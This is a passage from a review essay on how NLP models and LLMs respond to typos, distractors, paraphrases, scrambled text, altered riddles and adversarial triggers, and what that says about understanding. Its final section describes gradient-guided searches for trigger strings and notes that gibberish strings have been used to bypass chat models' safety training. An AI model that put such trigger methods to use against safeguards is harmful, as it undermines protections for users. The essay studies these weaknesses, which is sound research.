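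Sensitivity to typos was also a poor guide to how well a system handled clean text. From English to French, OPUS scored 87.7 on clean text and NLLB 88.1, but the estimated losses from swapped letters were 71.0 for OPUS and 21.8 for NLLB. The larger loss may be explained more simply by OPUS having learned too little about misspelt words to connect them with the words it knew than by it having no grasp of English, which would make it hard to explain why it translated correctly spelt English almost as well as NLLB did.

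Size doesn't fully explain the improvement. Two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) were affected very differently, and one lost nearly as much as OPUS. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) also found that size was not the only factor. It tested models of up to 13 billion parameters on typos from Wikipedia edits, and all of them lost accuracy.

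### One distracting sentence

Misspellings damage the words a model needs, but Jia and Liang left those words intact and added distracting sentences to the passages. A program built each sentence from the question by changing key words and inserting a ready-made false answer. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."

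When Jia and Liang added an irrelevant sentence to each test passage, the average F1 score of sixteen reading systems published by 2017 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four systems they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence. When people made new mistakes, they took the answer from that sentence only 27.3% of the time.

The questions the systems still got right also suggest that the systems matched words. For one system, 41.5% of these questions shared a four-word sequence with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

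Retraining one system on passages with distracting sentences protected it mostly against the kind of distractor it had trained on. Its score under attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but dropped to 39.2 when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and used different false answers. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar false answers, without getting much better at identifying which sentence answered the question.

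### Brittlebench: edits to exam questions

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran a much broader test on newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5. They edited questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions. The edits fall into four groups:

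- **Word-level edits** add typos, delete common words such as "of", split or merge words, or insert extra spaces.
- **Padding** puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- **Added context** gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- **Paraphrases** by GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, change the question's vocabulary, its syntax or both.

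The typos are dense. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being chosen for one. For comparison, Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, print a sample question that begins "Which ov thr following fallacies happens which slmeone concludes". Fewer than a third of the words in the whole question are wrong.

Romanou and colleagues define "meaning-preserving" relative to the task. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits (typos, deleted words, split words and merged words) against that standard. Only five were classified as having lost crucial information, a reported preservation rate of 99.8%.

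That figure is probably too high. Three human experts judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 almost never reported a loss of information, most of the remaining 6% must be cases where the experts did. If the experts were right and a model could only guess among four options on those questions, Claude Opus 4.5's score would fall by about three points from those questions alone. Some of its measured drop may therefore come from questions that the edits made unanswerable.

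The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. A typical edit lowers accuracy by less.

| Model | Accuracy on clean text (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
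| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score the most, by an average of 6.49 points, while typos lowered it by 4.28. Typos lowered GPT-5's score the most, by an average of 9.32 points. These averages are imprecise because they cover only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's average loss from typos runs from 4.08 to 17.22 points.

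Larger models did only slightly better on word-level edits. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but its worst drop was less than two points smaller. Padding had more erratic effects. Quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy to 21.87%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that merely misunderstood the questions should still score about 25%, so many of its answers were probably in a form that the scoring program could not read.

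The largest drops came on a code-writing test, but they are little evidence about whether models grasp meaning. Word-level edits cut Llama 3.3-70B's score from 47.56% to 1.83%. When an edit split words in the instructions, models often copied the stray spaces into their programs, producing lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which have the right logic but cannot run.

### Rewording a question

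Paraphrases come closer to testing meaning, because they change the wording while leaving every word legible. Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing on them. GPT-5 lost up to 5.66 points, though the interval is again wide (0.69 to 12.35). Human raters gave about 98% of the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality. But Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may rewrite questions into the standard phrasing that other language models handle most easily, which would make the test too lenient.

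*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) compared how changes of vocabulary and changes of syntax affected the scores of 23 models. It used MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), SQuAD (the reading test that Jia and Liang attacked) and AMEGA (a medical benchmark). Changing the vocabulary lowered scores more on average, especially on MMLU. Changing the syntax left the ranking of models on MMLU almost unchanged, with a Kendall's τ of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. On SQuAD and AMEGA, τ was 0.87. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so about one pair changed places on MMLU and about 16 did on each of the other two tests.

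These paraphrases were not chosen to mislead any particular model, but *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for ones that do. One language model rewords a multiple-choice question. SECA keeps the rewordings that make the target model more likely to pick a particular wrong answer, and a second language model discards any that change the meaning. The process then repeats with the best remaining rewordings. In the paper's example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

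Liang and colleagues reworded 347 MMLU questions on which every target model had initially preferred the right answer. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 30 attempts led the model to choose a wrong answer and give a false or unfaithful explanation. The attacks succeeded 80.3% of the time against Llama-3-3B, 81.2% against Llama-3-8B and 36.9% against Qwen-2.5-7B, all of which are small models.

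When asked the original question 30 times, the same three models still failed at least once on 48.2%, 63.5% and 10.2% of questions. If every question had the same 2.2% chance of an error on each attempt, about 48% of questions would fail at least once in 30 attempts. With a 5.3% chance, about 80% would. The rewording clearly made errors more likely, but an attack success rate of 80% doesn't mean that the model usually gets the reworded question wrong.

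Some of the rewordings also changed the meaning. When two people checked the program's judgements, one rejected 23% of the rewordings it had accepted as equivalent and the other rejected 32%. SECA's lead author, Buyun Liang, nevertheless writes in an account for the University of Pennsylvania that "Nothing about the meaning changes; only the wording does." Liang and colleagues report a near-zero rate of meaning errors, but they measured it with the same model that filtered the rewordings, so it can't reveal that model's mistakes. The search may favour such mistakes, since a question whose meaning has shifted is more likely to get a different answer.

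### How much of the variation comes from wording

An average drop in accuracy doesn't show whether an edit affects the same questions each time or different ones. Romanou and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. They score each answer $Y$ as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and split the total variance in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{D}\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[Y \mid D]\big)}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{P}(Y \mid D)\big]}_{\text{differences between wordings}}$$

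Here $D$ is the question and $P$ is the wording. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total.

Suppose a model answers question A correctly under all four of its wordings and question B correctly under two of four. Six of the eight answers are right, so the mean is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance across wordings is 0 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, which averages to 0.125. The brittleness score is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

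Wording accounted for roughly half the variance in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. This share, the brittleness score, shows how a model's errors are distributed, so it has to be read together with the number of errors. A score of one half doesn't mean that half the answers changed. If a model gets 99 questions right under all four wordings and one question right under only two of them, it answers 99.5% correctly but still scores about one half, because it makes no other errors. A model that gets one question right and another wrong under every wording scores zero, despite its errors.

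Romanou and colleagues also ran each wording only once. A model whose output is partly random can give different answers to the same prompt, and the brittleness score counts that variation as an effect of wording. They therefore treat the score as an upper limit on that effect.

### Flips that a stable average hides

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured this random variation directly. They placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made from random letters, before unchanged questions from four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten blocks of invented words.

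Average accuracy can hide many changes in a model's answers. If the extra text turns eight right answers into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into right ones in a set of 100 questions, accuracy stays the same even though 16 answers have changed.

But asking the same questions twice, without changing the text, could have the same result. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of getting each of 50 questions right, and always gives the same answer to the other 50. On each of the first 50, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is the same. On average, eight answers would change from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right.

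Zhang and colleagues therefore compare probabilities of success. For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the model's chance of answering correctly with the extra text minus its chance without it. Their instability measure is the average size of this change, ignoring its direction:

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \Delta_i \rvert$$

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of how often a model gets a question right. If it is right half the time, two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 12.5 percentage points on average, purely by chance. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew simulated "before" and "after" sets from the answers given without extra text, and subtracted the instability they found. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, chance accounted for 2.2 of GPT-5.5's 4.6 points of instability and 2.1 of GPT-5.4's 6.7.

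The table shows what remained for these two OpenAI models, with reasoning turned off. The last column gives the average fall in accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy without extra text | Change in average | Instability | Fall in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
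| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 11.5 | −1.5 | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | GPT-5.5 | 50.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | GPT-5.4 | 31.0 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |

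Picking the worst tenth of questions exaggerates the fall in accuracy, because some questions land there by chance. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to choose the questions and the other half to measure the fall. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy on those questions still fell by 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4, so irrelevant text has a real effect on a minority of questions.

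The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, whereas two halves of the same model's answers had an average correlation of 0.73. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to change than clear ones. Questions on which the model's answers already varied were somewhat more likely to change, in either direction. This pattern looks more like a disturbance that changes each model's least certain answers than a shared inability to understand certain kinds of sentence.

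More training doesn't necessarily remove the problem. After the additional training that turns a base model into an assistant, Qwen3.5-9B was slightly more accurate on MMLU, but its instability rose from 3.7 to 6.3 points.

### Mathematics and step-by-step reasoning

A 2023 study by Freda Shi and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that irrelevant information also substantially reduced models' accuracy in arithmetic reasoning. In Brittlebench, padding alone cut Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 65.05% to 20.47%. Llama 3.3-70B lost less than five points to the same edits, and adding context to the prompt raised its score by almost 12 points. A general inability to understand word problems would not explain why padding hurt one model so much more than the other.

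According to Kodavali and Singh, the benchmark GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turns GSM8K problems into templates, and models do worse when the numbers change. This suggests that a model's success on the original problem depended partly on its particular numbers. The drop isn't oversensitivity, because new numbers usually change the correct answer.

If a model can work through a problem before answering, it has a chance to recover from a bad start. In Brittlebench, this helped only a little. Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning on questions with typos, deleted words or extra spaces. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points. (These drops are smaller than those in the Brittlebench table, partly because they are averages over three edits instead of the worst result.)

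Reasoning helped much more against irrelevant text. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to reason step by step on MMLU-Pro, its instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points. GPT-5.4 also became much more stable when allowed even a little reasoning. The studies used different models and measures, but the kind of edit could explain much of the difference. Irrelevant text leaves the question intact, so a model can still work out the answer, whereas more reasoning may not recover information that a typo or a deleted word has removed.

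The types of error support this explanation. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify the mistakes that irrelevant text caused in GPT-5.4's answers when reasoning was off. On MMLU-Pro, 61.6% were slips in carrying out a suitable method, such as wrong arithmetic or choosing the wrong option after a correct derivation. Only 6.3% came from solving the wrong problem, though the share was 19.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. With high reasoning effort, the calculation errors largely disappeared, but GPT-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. These remaining errors are better evidence of misunderstanding than the slips.

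## Answers that stay the same when the meaning is changed or destroyed

An answer that stays the same when the meaning changes is more direct evidence against understanding than an answer that changes after a typo. If someone removes or reverses the part of a text that settles the answer, and the model answers as before, it must have based its answer on something other than the part that was edited.

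This inference only works if the edit removes the information, which human readers have to confirm. The model also needs some way to respond differently. For example, a classifier with three labels has to pick one of them even for gibberish.

### Questions cut down to a word or two

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses a method called input reduction to study which words a model relies on. The method repeatedly deletes the least important word from a text for as long as the model's answer stays the same. Like TextFooler, it ranks words by how much the model's confidence would drop without them, but it estimates this drop from the gradient to save time.

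The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to the single word "did", though one would expect the important words to be the last ones left. The question-answering system still gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

In another case, the passage says that the Broncos practised at Stanford University and the Panthers used a facility at San Jose State. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the first word removed was "Broncos". Without that word, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, but the system still chose Stanford with about 90% confidence. The passage uses the verb "practiced" only for the Broncos, so the system may have found its answer just by matching that verb.

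Questions about passages shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and the second sentences of NLI pairs shrank to 1.5. People scored 31.7 out of 100 on the shortened questions, compared with 80.6 on the full ones. On NLI pairs where the right answer was contradiction, people still got 60.6% right (down from 76.2%), so some of the shortened texts contained usable clues.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because Feng and colleagues searched for deletions that left the model's answer unchanged but did not do the same for each person. Both language systems also predate BERT.

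### Scrambled sentences

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) tested RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on NLI pairs with their words shuffled. They made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, with every word out of its original place. For 98.7% of the pairs in MultiNLI, RoBERTa labeled at least one shuffled version correctly.

That figure means very little, because a model that picked one of the three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts, and so would score about 100%. The average is more informative. When RoBERTa labelled the original pair correctly, it gave the same label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions. Random guessing would give 33%, and a model that ignored word order completely would give 100%. InferSent, an older recurrent network, kept the correct label 84.2% of the time, so RoBERTa, a transformer, was using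 word order more.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, alphabetically sorted the words of the second sentence in each MultiNLI pair. A smaller RoBERTa model kept its answer on 79% of pairs, with an average confidence of about 95%. One sorted sentence read "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and the model predicted with 97% confidence that the first sentence entailed it.

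They also trained a model only on shuffled sentences. On ordinary MultiNLI sentences, it reached about 97% of the accuracy of a normally trained model. Word order therefore contributes very little to a good score on this dataset, and a model that neglects it there may do so because using it would barely improve its score.

One way to estimate how much meaning scrambling destroys is to ask people to label the scrambled text. When Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers to label damaged NLI pairs, accuracy was 35%, compared with 77% on the originals. But those pairs covered nine kinds of damage, some of which deleted or replaced half the words, so 35% isn't the human score for reordering alone. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts, who labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because the researchers had selected pairs it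 got right.

An expert who scores 58% where chance is 33% is recovering some of the meaning. In one shuffled pair, the second sentence became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", which can hardly mean anything except that there are boats close to bars and restaurants.

### An option to reject the input

This suggests a more charitable reading of the results. Someone who receives a garbled question often does well to guess the intended question. A model that gives a scrambled sentence the same label as the original may be doing something similar, and these tests gave it no way to reject the input.

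Sinha and colleagues considered two things a model sensitive to word order might do: label every scrambled pair neutral, because a meaningless sentence entails and contradicts nothing, or fail to decipher the sentences and choose labels at random. RoBERTa did neither. However, a model could also reasonably reconstruct the likely original, which would produce much the same labels as ignoring word order. RoBERTa's high confidence is harder to defend, since a careful reader would be less sure of a reconstruction than of a clear sentence.

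Gupta and colleagues added a fourth label, "invalid", and trained RoBERTa on damaged examples as well as normal ones. It then identified 97.1% of the damaged MultiNLI inputs, while its accuracy on normal pairs fell only slightly, from 87.3% to 85.4%. The model could evidently detect the damage when trained to do so, but this doesn't establish that it understood the undamaged sentences, because a system can learn to recognise disordered text without understanding ordered text.

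A more decisive test would use clear, grammatical sentences whose correct answer is among the options. Two studies from 2019 did this.

### Word overlap in place of grammar

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models were using a shortcut, which was to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence built from its words. Shared words don't make one sentence entail another, but the assumption usually gives the right answer in MultiNLI's training data, where 2,158 examples fit it and only 261 contradict it.

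Consider two pairs with the same second sentence:

- "The judge was paid by the actor." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge?
- "The actor was paid by the judge." Does it follow that the actor paid the judge?

"The actor paid the judge" follows from the first opening sentence but not from the second, in which the judge paid the actor. The two opening sentences contain exactly the same words, so a model has to use the grammar to work out who paid. Both include every word of "The actor paid the judge", so the shortcut gives "entailment" twice and is wrong the second time.

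McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs of this general kind. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong one for the rest. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any arrangement, so that a model couldn't rely on general knowledge about who usually does what.

BERT and three older models were trained on MultiNLI, and BERT scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On HANS, all four models were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong answer, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. BERT did better than the others on some types of pair. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

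A score of zero is more revealing than 50% would be, because it suggests that the model consistently applies a wrong rule. A model that couldn't make sense of the sentences should sometimes be right by luck. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they weren't using this rule. Three linguists averaged 97%.

BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Yoav Goldberg in which the same version of BERT did well on subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT performed very well on HANS.

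The improvement didn't always extend to new types of sentence. In one experiment, the added examples included many passive sentences from which the second sentence did not follow, but none from which it did. BERT then got 0% on passives where it did follow, such as the first pair above, apparently because it had replaced its old shortcut with a new one and treated passives as a sign that the second sentence did not follow.

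### Arguments with balanced cue words

BERT's score on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task was one of the results that looked most like understanding. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the system has to choose which of two further statements connects them. BERT scored 77% in its best run, close to the 80% average of people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this score suspicious because the task requires world knowledge that the items don't supply.

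In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The options are:

- Other search engines do not redirect to Google.
- All other search engines redirect to Google.

The first option is correct, since people only have a real choice if the alternatives don't lead back to Google. But a system could also choose it because it contains "not". In 64% of the items, "not" appeared in just one of the two options, and that option was correct 61% of the time. Other common words also helped predict the answer. When Niven and Kao hid the claim and the reason and showed BERT only the two options, it still reached 71% accuracy in its best run.

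They then made a second version of each item by reversing the claim. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the reason and the options stay the same, the second option becomes correct. A system that looks only at the options will choose the same one both times, so it will get one right and one wrong, and must score 50% on the whole test. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

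Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair description of what it learned from this dataset, which has only 1,210 training examples, but the result doesn't show what BERT could have learned from a larger dataset without the hints.

### Sentence templates tied to subject areas

BERT's shortcuts came from training on one narrow task, but later models learn from trillions of words on many subjects. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models can still learn a subtler shortcut, inferring a text's subject area from its grammatical pattern, or "syntactic template". In their main example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The second question is meaningless but has the same template as the first: an adverb, a verb, a name and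 another verb.

In their first experiment, they created the shortcut deliberately. They trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, further on 21,606 statements of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own template. The templates were vague so that their wording wouldn't reveal which kind of fact they went with.

They then gave the models statements with the last word missing and varied the rest in four ways. The table shows how each variation changes a statement about Paris and France, and how often the models supplied the right word across all kinds of fact. In the last column, the wording came from a different kind of fact, such as wording for genres in a statement about a country. Each cell gives the results for the models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, in that order.

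| Condition | Example | Right kind of fact (%) | Different kind (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with | 93 / 92 / 94 | 42 / 51 / 40 |
| Synonym | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to | 91 / 91 / 93 | 40 / 43 / 42 |
| Antonym | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with | 90 / 90 / 93 | 41 / 49 / 56 |
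| Nonsense | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under | 24 / 22 / 13 | 25 / 27 / 24 |
| Paraphrase | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and | 53 / 75 / 84 | 44 / 63 / 50 |

The models did better with antonyms, which keep the template and are supposed to reverse the meaning, than with paraphrases, which keep the meaning and change the template. This is the best evidence in the experiment that grammar was overriding meaning, but it is weaker because the antonyms don't always reverse the meaning. To "lack a detachment" from France is, if anything, to be attached to it, so "France" is a sensible answer. Another antonym statement, which begins "Common ignorance suggests" and says that one thing "rarely" connects to another, is a clearer reversal.

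The drop in the last column also has a milder interpretation. Because the wording was vague, the models had almost nothing but the template to indicate which kind of fact to supply, and they had learned in training that a particular template meant genre. When they completed it with something other than a country, they were doing what they had learned to do. The experiment shows that large models readily learn such a link when the training data contains it, but it is weaker evidence that they ignore meaning when the meaning is clear.

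The Paris example is unrepresentative. The models completed only 13% to 24% of nonsense statements correctly, and they did no better with the right template than with a wrong one, so the template alone wasn't producing the answers. When a model answers "France" to a meaningless question about Paris, a simpler explanation is that the two names are strongly associated.

In a second experiment, Shaib and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in models as their developers released them. They used instructions from FlanV2, a training collection that puts many tasks into fixed templates. The table covers two of these tasks, NLI and judging the sentiment of tweets. Each cell gives the accuracy (%) on templates that Shaib and colleagues count as familiar for the item, then the accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

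| Task | Model | Synonym | Antonym | Nonsense | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | OLMo-2-7B | 85 → 48 | 46 → 33 | 15 → 14 | 59 → 24 |
| Tweets | Llama 4 Maverick | 33 → 33 | 67 → 22 | 83 → 56 | 50 → 67 |
| Tweets | GPT-4o | 69 → 36 | 50 → 14 | 50 → 50 | 75 → 57 |
| NLI | OLMo-2-7B | 61 → 46 | 35 → 29 | 33 → 31 | 48 → 43 |
| NLI | Llama 4 Maverick | 84 → 81 | 53 → 53 | 60 → 56 | 72 → 73 |
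| NLI | GPT-4o | 44 → 21 | 89 → 72 | 89 → 74 | 33 → 21 |

Most of the figures fall, but the method itself causes part of the drop. A template counted as familiar for an item if the model had answered that item correctly with the template's exact wording, and as unfamiliar if it had answered wrongly. A model will do worse on slight variations of prompts it has already failed, whether or not it relies on templates.

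Some samples also appear to be tiny. Llama 4's first figures for tweets are all multiples of one sixth and its second figures are all multiples of one ninth, as they would be if the samples had six and nine items. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had been trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models.

Individual answers can still be informative. GPT-4o-mini was asked "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful tweet, and it replied that the attitude was positive. The question is clear, but the answer would be right only without the "not".

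### Riddles with the twist removed

Famous riddles offer a way to test models on clear text without training them first. In one, a father dies in a car crash that injures his son. The surgeon refuses to operate because the patient is the surgeon's son. The solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Riley Goodside, known for experiments with prompts, removed the puzzle by introducing "the emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", but still asked how this was possible.

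Ludditus (2025), a blogger, describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 insisted that the boy must have two fathers. In a conversation shared on Mistral AI's website, the company's chatbot answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. SciTechDaily reports that some models in a study made the same mistake. The study also changed a familiar dilemma in which parents refuse a blood transfusion for their child. In the changed version the parents had agreed to the transfusion, but many models still recommended overruling their refusal.

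Single conversations don't show how common these mistakes are. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, found the same pattern across a set of well-known puzzles. Models did very well on the originals but tended to fail versions that the researchers had made trivial.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, compared newer models with people. They took 30 riddles, which did not include the surgeon riddle, and changed a few words in each so that the obvious answer became correct. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday. Nine models answered every riddle ten times with extended reasoning turned off, and 100 people answered six riddles each.

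| Who answered | Original riddles (% correct) | Altered riddles (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick that wasn't there. Memory seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But remembering the originals doesn't always prevent a model from solving the altered versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and Gemini still solved 86% of the altered versions.

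People had an advantage here, because the researchers excluded the few answers from participants who already knew the riddle, and someone who has never heard a riddle can't be misled by remembering its solution. A fairer comparison would use people who know the original riddles well. People do overlook altered details in familiar questions. In the Moses illusion, they answer a question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark without noticing that it should say Noah.

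Guessing at the speaker's intention may also be sensible in this test. People normally ask "How is this possible?" when they are posing a puzzle, and a user who types "Monday" may have misremembered the riddle. The models were also told to give "one definitive answer", which discouraged them from pointing out that the question looked odd. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if looking for a trick is reasonable, the models still don't check whether the problem contains one.

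That reply is too strong, because the models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to the original riddles but only 49.7% of their answers to the altered ones. The changed words clearly had some effect, but not a reliable one. The charitable reading also doesn't cover every case. Nobody writes "emphatically male" by accident, so a model that answers "mother" hasn't made a sensible guess about what the user meant.

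Mathematics problems can produce the same kind of error. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites known problems so that the answer is a different quantity, and finds that models sometimes give the answer to the original. This happens less often on newer benchmarks, which models are less likely to have seen in training. In one case, the rewrite changed the correct answer from 20 to −1. The model correctly worked out −1, rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative, and then used a false calculation to get 20.

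## Strings that are nonsense to people but informative to models

Some strings that people can't interpret steer a model towards a particular answer. The prompt "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", for example, leads the chat model Vicuna-7B to explain how stars form. David Lobina cites such strings in arguing that language models have no grasp of meaning, and others have used them to bypass the safety training of chat models. If a model responds to gibberish much as it does to English, it may be handling all strings alike, without regard to meaning, or it may have learned a broader code than English, in which some of these strings are meaningful.

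### One word that changes thousands of answers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that would push a model towards a chosen answer on any input from a dataset. They used the same kind of gradient-guided search as HotFlip, but averaged the gradient over many texts:

$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\big]$$

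Here $t$ is the trigger, $x$ is a text from the dataset, $t; x$ is the two joined together, and $\tilde{y}$ is the answer the attacker wants.

Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews cut an LSTM classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In natural language inference, Wallace and colleagues added only the word "nobody" before the second sentence of SNLI pairs whose correct answer was entailment. The accuracy of three models, all with designs older than BERT, fell from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.5%.

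"Nobody" is an ordinary word, and its effect comes from the statistics of the dataset. Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word $w$ goes with each label $l$ by their pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\operatorname{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

PMI is zero if the word and the label are independent. If a third of all pairs were contradictions, but 90% of pairs containing "nobody" were, the PMI would be log(0.9 ÷ 0.333), or about 1. In SNLI, "nobody" has the highest PMI with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then added other words with a high PMI, without running the search. One model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

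Some of the changed answers are defensible. A reader might take "nobody" as an attempt to deny the sentence after it, and another trigger, "sad", adds a detail that the first sentence may not support. The changes caused by "tv" are harder to defend. Accuracy fell much less on pairs whose correct answer was contradiction, by 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is because the models predicted entailment mainly from word overlap, the shortcut that McCoy and colleagues studied, and a fixed word can't create overlap with every first sentence.

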